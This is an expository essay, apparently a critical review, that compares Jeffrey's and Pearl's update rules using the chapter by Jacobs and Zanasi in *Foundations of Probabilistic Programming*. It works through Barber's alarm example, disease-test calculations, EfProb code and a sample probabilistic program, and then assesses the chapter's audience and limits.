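Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche argued in 2005 that the rules differ in how one specifies the evidence. In the passage Jacobs quotes, they write that Jeffrey's rule needs evidence described by "the effect it has on beliefs once accepted", and Pearl's rule needs it described "in terms of its strength only". Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl had earlier called these two ways of describing evidence "all things considered" and "nothing else considered".

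Barber's calculation is right if the speaker has already taken into account how rarely the alarm sounds and now believes with probability 0.7 that it did. The chapter's calculation is right if the speaker's impression is 7/3 times as likely when the alarm is sounding as when it is not. This is the case, for example, if the speaker is a hard-of-hearing neighbour who reports correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the alarm is sounding.

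In ordinary English, "I am 70% sure that it sounded" states a resulting belief, which favours Barber. But people often judge a noise without considering how rare alarms are. Their figure then describes only the noise, and Pearl's rule adds the missing base rate.

One way to tell whether a speaker's percentage reports the strength of the evidence or a belief is to ask what the speaker would have said after hearing nothing informative. Jacobs shows that a predicate with the same non-zero value everywhere changes nothing under Pearl's rule, while a state equal to the prediction changes nothing under Jeffrey's. A speaker who would have said "50%" is therefore reporting strength, and one who would have said "1%" is reporting a belief. If Jeffrey's rule were applied to the first speaker's answer, with weights of 50% each, it would put the probability of a burglary at 49.5% on the basis of no information.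 If Pearl's rule were applied to the second speaker's answer, with the values 0.01 and 0.99, it would lower the probability to 0.02%, because it would count the rarity of alarms twice.

The choice of rule is clearer in some examples. Jacobs takes one from Joseph Halpern's *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2003), in which someone glimpses an object in a dim room and then "ascribes probability .7 to it being green or blue". The prior probability of green or blue was 0.4. Jacobs finds the wording neutral between the rules, but 0.7 is the observer's new probability, and Pearl's rule contradicts this by giving 14/23, or about 0.61.

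Jacobs argues, against Chan and Darwiche, that one cannot always specify evidence by its effect. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and for 5% of everyone else. Someone reads a result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a disease probability of 12%, and Pearl's gives 3%. The test is a channel from disease to result, and if we use it to predict the result from Jeffrey's 12%, the probability of a positive is only about 15%, not 80%. Jacobs proves that the prediction after the update matches the evidence when the channel is deterministic, but points out that it need not match for other channels.

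The calculation is correct, but the 15% is the probability that a *second* test on the same patient would be positive. Belief about the test already taken must be computed from the joint state of disease and test result. The channel from this joint state to the test result is deterministic, so Jeffrey's rule applied to the joint state gives exactly 80%. Chan and Darwiche's distinction holds as long as "effect" means the effect on belief about the observation itself.

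### From the 2018 preprint to the 2020 chapter

In the preprint of their chapter, Jacobs and Zanasi don't mention Jeffrey's rule. They call Barber's solution "a clear case of mixing up states and predicates". Their main objection is that Barber applies the weights 0.7 and 0.3 at the end, to two probabilities of burglary, although the weights were originally about the alarm. Jacobs and Zanasi would instead apply them to the alarm at the start, then use the channel to turn them into a predicate on burglary and earthquake. They call this predicate "the only reasonable answer".

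It is the only reasonable answer if q is a predicate, but whether to treat q as a predicate is in dispute. Barber also does not move the weights from the alarm to the burglary. If the alarm has probability 0.7, and the evidence bears on burglary only through the alarm, the law of total probability requires averaging the probabilities of burglary given alarm and given no alarm, with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

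Jacobs and Zanasi also argue from the generality of predicates. A predicate can express being 70% sure of having heard the alarm and 20% sure of having heard none, whereas Barber's method needs numbers that add up to 1. They also imagine a drunken witness who is certain of both. Pearl's rule gives sensible results in these cases, raising the probability of a burglary to 3.4% in the first and leaving it at 1% in the second. But this only shows that the rule accepts more inputs. Final beliefs of 70% and 20% in two alternatives that exhaust the possibilities are incoherent, so a method for final beliefs should reject them.

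In the published version, Jacobs and Zanasi drop the accusation, the drunken witness and the argument about weighing. They identify Barber's method as Jeffrey's rule, describe two interpretations of uncertain evidence, and conclude only that their own calculation "seems most appropriate". Earlier in the chapter, however, they still cite this example as a case of confusion between states and predicates in the literature.

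Both versions call Barber's reading "ontological" and their own "epistemological", the same labels they give to states and predicates in general. The labels fit badly here because Barber's definition of soft evidence, which the preprint quotes, refers to "the strength of our belief". The 70% can be somebody's belief under either rule, and the choice between the rules depends on whether that belief already includes the prior.

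### Correction, improvement and order

The chapter cites Jacobs's 2019 paper, which describes Jeffrey's rule as *correction* and Pearl's as *improvement*. On this view, Jeffrey's rule is for adjusting to a surprising new state of affairs, and Pearl's is for smoothly factoring in additional information. Jacobs and Zanasi prefer Pearl's rule for the alarm example because nothing in Barber's wording suggests a surprise.

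Jacobs concedes that this guidance "remains vague", and his own treatment of the alarm supports this. He writes that correction seems more natural because there is no surprise to correct, and that Barber nevertheless chose improvement. He has evidently switched the two names, since his reason supports improvement and Barber's calculation is correction. Even with the names switched back, the criterion doesn't settle the case, because an alarm that sounds with a probability of 1% is a surprise whenever it sounds.

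A better case for Jeffrey's rule is an example that Jacobs takes from Franz Dietrich, Christian List and Richard Bradley. Ann is considering Bob for a job and thinks he is as likely to be competent as not. She opens his letter to find out whether he has experience. Learning that he does would raise the probability of competence to 4/5, but she first notices his poor written English and lowers the probability to 1/8. If she then reads that he has experience, ordinary conditioning raises it to 4/11.

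Ann's model contains no variable for the quality of Bob's English, so she has a revised belief but no likelihoods. That seems to me a clearer reason to use Jeffrey's rule than surprise. However, the example cannot distinguish the two rules numerically, because Ann's prior for competence was uniform and Pearl's rule with the values 1/8 and 7/8 therefore gives the same result.

The order of the evidence matters only for Jeffrey's rule. Suppose one report makes us 70% sure of the alarm and another makes us 40% sure. Under Pearl's rule, the ratios 7:3 and 4:6 multiply to 14:9 in either order, and the final belief in the alarm is about 1.5%. If we apply Jeffrey's rule to the joint state, the last report replaces the earlier one. The final probability of a burglary is 69.3% if the 70% report comes last and 39.6% if the 40% report does.

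Jacobs counts the order-independence of Pearl's rule as a mathematical advantage, but he doesn't think the order-dependence of Jeffrey's rule is always a defect. He cites a design for multi-agent systems that deliberately replaces one agent's belief about a shared variable with another's. Replacement is also correct if each report is "all things considered", because the later report already takes the earlier one into account, but it is wrong if the reports come from two witnesses who have not spoken to each other.

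### The check on the joint state

Near the end of their chapter, Jacobs and Zanasi recompute the answer to the alarm example by crossover inference on the joint state of all four variables. They get 2.3% again, which they regard as "further support" for their method.

The check cannot provide that support, because it would expose an arithmetical error but not a wrong choice of rule. As Jacobs and Zanasi note, Theorem 9.16 guarantees that crossover and transformer inference agree for every predicate. Once they had chosen q, the second calculation therefore had to give 2.3%. Jeffrey's rule passes the same check if we condition the joint state on "alarm" and on "no alarm", average the two results with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and marginalise. By the same theorem, each of the two updates agrees with its counterpart in the network, so the answer is again 69.3%.

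### What each rule improves

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, replaces the words "improvement" and "correction" with two inequalities. Under Pearl's rule, the validity of the evidence q in the predicted state never falls:

(c ≫ σ_P) ⊨ q ≥ (c ≫ σ) ⊨ q,

where σ_P is the updated state. This follows from the fact that conditioning on a predicate never lowers that predicate's own validity. The increase equals the predicate's variance divided by its validity, and a variance is never negative.

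For Jeffrey's rule the relevant quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far a prediction ω is from an observed distribution τ:

D(τ, ω) = Σ τ(y)·ln(τ(y)/ω(y)).

D is zero exactly when its two arguments are equal. Jacobs proves that D(τ, c ≫ σ_J) ≤ D(τ, c ≫ σ), where σ_J is the state after Jeffrey's update. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, all with positive predicted probability. Its proof is much harder than the one for Pearl's rule, and Jacobs leaves open whether a simpler proof exists.

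Neither inequality has to hold for the other rule. In a small example with two causes and three effects, where Jacobs uses the same numbers as predicate and as state, Jeffrey's rule lowers the validity from 0.3107 to 0.3102, and Pearl's rule slightly raises the divergence.

The theorems don't say that each rule is *best* at its own aim, and in the alarm example Jeffrey's rule does better at both:

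| | Validity of (0.7, 0.3) | Divergence from (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.304 | 2.62 |
| After Pearl's rule | 0.309 | 2.04 |
| After Jeffrey's rule | 0.574 | 0.0004 |

This is no argument for Barber's answer. If 0.7 and 0.3 are likelihoods, there is no reason to want predictions to resemble them.

### Individuals and populations

Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, suggest another way to choose: ask whether we want to learn about an individual or about a population. In their example, 5% of people have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those with the disease and negative for 95% of those without it. Someone takes three tests, two positive and one negative. Jacobs and Stein write three short programs in the probabilistic language WebPPL and invite readers to judge which is right:

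| Program | Method | Disease probability |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on each of the three results | Repeated Pearl updates | 64% |
| Draw one of the three results at random, then condition on a test matching it | One Pearl update with the values 2/3 and 1/3 | 9% |
| Draw one of the three results at random, then run a complete inference for it | Jeffrey's rule | 33% |

The third program differs from the second only in that it does the inference in a separate inner run, a technique called *nested inference*. Without it, conditioning also changes the distribution of the randomly drawn result. Most people test negative, so negative draws match far more often, and the share of positive draws among the surviving runs falls from 67% to 17%. The inner run keeps that share at 67%.

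For one person whose three tests err independently, 64% is correct. The 33% is the proportion of patients who will have the disease at a clinic that enrols two people with a positive test for every one with a negative test. With 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative results, the first program's answer is practically 100%, while the other two programs' answers do not change.

Even for populations, a single use of Jeffrey's rule may not give the proportion who have the disease. If two thirds of a whole population tested positive, the test's error rates would imply that about 73% had the disease. Jeffrey's rule moves the estimate from the prior of 5% only to 33%. Repeating the update, with each answer as the next prior, converges to the 73% figure. This repeated updating is a simple case of *expectation maximisation*, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

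Jacobs and Stein also define a separate way to calculate the likelihood of the data for each rule, and show that each rule increases its own likelihood. They derive Jeffrey's rule from variational inference, a method for finding the closest approximation to a distribution within a restricted family. Barber's sentence still needs interpreting, because his 70% is one person's confidence about one noise, not a proportion of repeated results.

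## The chapter as an introduction for probabilistic-programming researchers

Jacobs and Zanasi posted a preprint of their chapter in April 2018. Cambridge University Press published the final version online on 18 November 2020, as chapter 9 (pages 295 to 332) of *Foundations of Probabilistic Programming*, and the printed book followed in 2021. The online edition is free to read.

Bart Jacobs, a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, works on the logic of probabilistic and quantum programs. Fabio Zanasi, who was at University College London when the chapter came out, works on string diagrams and program semantics.

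The volume grew out of a 2017 summer school in Braga, Portugal. In the preface, editors Gilles Barthe, Joost-Pieter Katoen and Alexandra Silva list "What is Bayesian probability theory?" first among their fundamental questions, and this is the chapter that deals with it.

Much of the chapter's content comes from two more technical papers by Jacobs and Zanasi. *A predicate/state transformer semantics for Bayesian learning* (2016) presents the framework in the language of category theory, the general mathematics of composition. *A Formal Semantics of Influence in Bayesian Reasoning* (2017) studies how evidence about one part of a joint state changes another part, and is the source of the term "crossover". This work builds on effectus theory, a branch of category theory that treats states, predicates and their transformations in the same way for ordinary, probabilistic and quantum computation.

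### How Jacobs and Zanasi pitch it

The chapter requires no category theory. In the technical papers, channels are the arrows of a Kleisli category, but a reader of the chapter only needs to know that channels compose associatively and that there is an identity channel. The rest requires only finite sums and functions.

Before the formal definitions come seven informal "perspectives", which Jacobs and Zanasi offer as prescriptions for how to look at probability:

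1. Make the state explicit.
2. Treat conditional probability as updating a state with a predicate.
3. Treat state and predicate transformation as basic operations.
4. Use channels as probabilistic functions.
5. Expect predicates to be fuzzy in general.
6. Treat marginalisation and weakening as operations.
7. Keep states and predicates apart.

The third perspective concerns the textbook expression Pr(X = a), which involves a set of possible outcomes, a state ω on that set, a function X from outcomes to values, and the event that X has the value a. Suppose the outcomes are the faces of a fair die and X gives "even" or "odd". We can pull the event "even" back along X to the faces 2, 4 and 6 and add up their probabilities. We can also push the die's distribution forward along X and read off the probability of "even". Both methods give 1/2, and the textbook expression doesn't distinguish them,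 but a programmer would see two different computations. The first tests the input, and the second runs the function on a random input.

The sixth perspective is about dropping and adding variables. Textbooks marginalise by leaving out a letter, so that ω(x, y) becomes ω(x). Jacobs and Zanasi instead use the function π1, which returns the first component of a pair. Pushing a joint state forward along π1 gives its first marginal, and pulling a predicate back along π1 weakens it:

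M1(ω) = π1 ≫ ω and p ⊗ 1 = π1 ≪ p.

The equation M1(ω) ⊨ p = ω ⊨ (p ⊗ 1) holds because forward and backward transformation always agree on validity. The proof of Theorem 9.16 uses this equation. Programmers regularly deal with both marginalisation, when a local variable goes out of scope, and weakening, when a condition on x keeps its meaning after someone declares y.

The examples are easy to follow because they come from standard textbooks. Jacobs and Zanasi answer six questions about the student network by transformer inference and again by crossover inference, so a reader can compare the two methods with each other and with Koller and Friedman's book.

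The notation takes more getting used to. A fair coin is written ½|heads⟩ + ½|tails⟩, with brackets borrowed from quantum theory that have no mathematical meaning here. "State" means a distribution, whereas in Barber's textbook it means a single value of a variable. Dependent joint states are called "entwined". Jacobs admits in his 2018 algorithm paper that the formalism departs from standard notation and terminology, and hopes the algorithm will be reason enough to look into the formalism.

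### EfProb

For longer calculations, the chapter refers readers to EfProb, a Python library that Cho and Jacobs introduced in 2017. Its code closely resembles the formulas. The operators `>>` and `<<` are the two transformations, `/` is conditioning, `@` is ⊗ and `*` composes channels. Backward inference, ω|(c ≪ q), is written `omega / (c << q)`, and forward inference is `c >> (omega / p)`. The library also handles continuous distributions, which can be mixed with discrete ones, and has a separate language for quantum probability.

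Jacobs and Cho say on their *EfProb* page that the library is "still actively developed" and that new versions will appear regularly. The page is undated, but it lists no article newer than 2018 and includes this chapter only as a preprint, so the statement is probably years old. Later papers from Jacobs's group also use other software, such as WebPPL in 2023 and pgmpy in 2025.

The page has the library, an incomplete manual, and code files for several of the articles, but no code for this chapter. Anyone who wants to reproduce the student network has to write the code themselves, and might do better to start with a more widely used library.

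### The blood-pressure example as a program

The chapter contains no probabilistic programs, which is a pity, since they make the connection easier to see. The following translation of the blood-pressure example does not come from Jacobs and Zanasi. The function `rate` returns the disease rate (0.05, 0.10 or 0.15) for each pressure level.

```
bp = sample(low: 1/8, medium: 1/2, high: 3/8)
disease = sample(yes: rate(bp), no: 1 - rate(bp))
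observe(disease == no)
return bp
```

A simple way to run this is to execute it many times, throw away every run in which the `observe` line fails, and count the returned values in the rest. Each line matches something in the chapter:

| Line | Counterpart in the chapter |
|---|---|
| First `sample` | The state β |
| Second `sample` | The channel s, applied to a copy of the blood pressure, which gives a joint state of both variables |
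| `observe` | Conditioning the joint state on "no disease", weakened to a predicate on pairs |
| `return bp` | Marginalisation to blood pressure |

Read in this way, the program does crossover inference. The validity of the evidence, 71/80, is the proportion of runs that survive the `observe` line. Transformer inference corresponds to a shorter program:

```
bp = sample(low: 1/8, medium: 1/2, high: 3/8)
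weight(1 - rate(bp))
return bp
```

This version weights each run by the value of the pulled-back predicate at `bp`, a number between 0 and 1, instead of drawing a value for the disease and then testing it. The two programs give the same distribution, by Theorem 9.16.

The difference matters more when the evidence is rare. If we observe that the person *has* the disease, the first program keeps only about 112 of every 1,000 runs, while the second, which uses `weight(rate(bp))`, keeps all 1,000. Because those runs have unequal weights, they are equivalent to about 920 equally weighted runs by the usual measure of effective sample size.

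Practitioners already know this rewriting as summing out a discrete variable. The chapter gives programming researchers a proof that it is correct as long as no later line uses `disease`. Other laws in the chapter also provide rules for editing programs. Researchers can swap or merge two adjacent `observe` lines, because successive updates equal one update with the conjunction. They can also delete a `sample` line whose result is unused, because discarding a channel's output is the same as discarding its input.

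The position of the `observe` line also distinguishes prediction from explanation. The first program draws `bp` and then `disease`, tests `disease` with `observe`, and returns `bp`, which is explanation. If it tested `bp` before drawing `disease` and then returned `disease`, it would be doing prediction, or forward inference.

Haskell programmers may recognise channel composition from probability monads, where it is the standard way to run one random step after another. The chapter cites work on such monads but doesn't explain the connection.

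### What it leaves out

The translation above had to be done by hand because the chapter defines no programming language syntax and no rules that assign a channel to every program. It also has no loops or recursion, and even very simple loops fall outside its definitions. For example, a program that tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and returns the number of tosses will return n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n from 1 upwards. These probabilities add up to 1, but the distribution is not a state in the chapter's sense because a state has only finitely many outcomes.

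Allowing infinitely many outcomes would be easy, since sums would become infinite series. It is harder to say what a loop means in general, especially if it may never stop. At the start of chapter 1, Dahlqvist and colleagues ask with what probability a program halts and whether its expected halting time is polynomial. They give a semantics for a whole imperative language with both discrete and continuous distributions.

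Chapter 6, by Benjamin Kaminski, Joost-Pieter Katoen and Christoph Matheja, develops a backward calculus in Dijkstra's style for a program's expected running time. For example, the coin program makes one toss and then returns to its starting state half the time, so the expected number of tosses T satisfies T = 1 + T/2, which gives T = 2. This backward reasoning is much like predicate transformation, but Jacobs and Zanasi's predicates cannot express this expected number because their values cannot exceed 1.

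The restriction to discrete distributions is less fundamental. Jacobs and Zanasi say that a different choice of category gives continuous or even quantum probability, though they put the quantum case out of scope. In the continuous case, one difficulty is that their predicates take values between 0 and 1. A program that observes a measurement usually weights each run by a probability density, which can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. Dividing all the weights by 4 would turn them into a predicate without changing the update. But if the standard deviation is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, the density has no upper bound and no such division works. Chapter 2, by Sam Staton, covers a language that allows arbitrary weights.

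Barthe and colleagues write in their preface that probabilistic programs can represent models "far beyond the capabilities of Bayesian networks". The largest model in Jacobs and Zanasi's chapter is a Bayesian network with five nodes, so I would recommend the chapter as an introduction to Bayesian reasoning for people who know program semantics. I would recommend chapter 1 as an introduction to the semantics of probabilistic programs.

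### Who sends readers to it

The chapter evidently serves as the primer for Jacobs's own research programme, and most of the documented references to it are his. In the 2018 algorithm paper, he leaves out the category theory and string diagrams and cites the preprint of this chapter as "a recent (gentle) introduction". He cites it again for a fuller account of channels and for more about updating and Bayes' rule. The chapter also appears in the reference lists of his 2019 paper on Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules, his *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), and the 2025 paper by Jacobs and colleagues on compositional inference.

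The older of these references, such as the EfProb page, lead to the preprint. A newcomer should read the published version instead, because it is the only version in which Jacobs and Zanasi identify Barber's calculation in the alarm example as Jeffrey's rule.

There is little evidence that others use the chapter. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) cites it, but that is a work of category theory, and one of its authors, Mario Román, has also written a paper with Jacobs. There is also little public evidence that courses assign the chapter, although reading lists are often private. It may still be a good introduction, but its value to readers outside this small field is mostly untested.

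Readers who want more can turn to Jacobs's draft textbook, *Structured Probabilistic Reasoning*, which is on his website. He listed it as "in preparation" in 2023, and *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* still listed it that way in December 2025. Other researchers already cite the draft alongside the chapter, as in *Partial Markov Categories*.

Zanasi's recent work is closer to programming. In 2024 he and colleagues published *A complete axiomatisation of equivalence for discrete probabilistic programming*, which uses string diagrams to give a set of equations that suffice to derive every equivalence between programs in a small discrete language. These equations go well beyond the few editing rules above, and the paper supplies the programming language that the 2020 chapter lacks. The category-theory wiki nLab also lists two 2025 papers by Zanasi and Lorenzin on Bayesian networks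 and Markov random fields, which are like Bayesian networks but have undirected connections.
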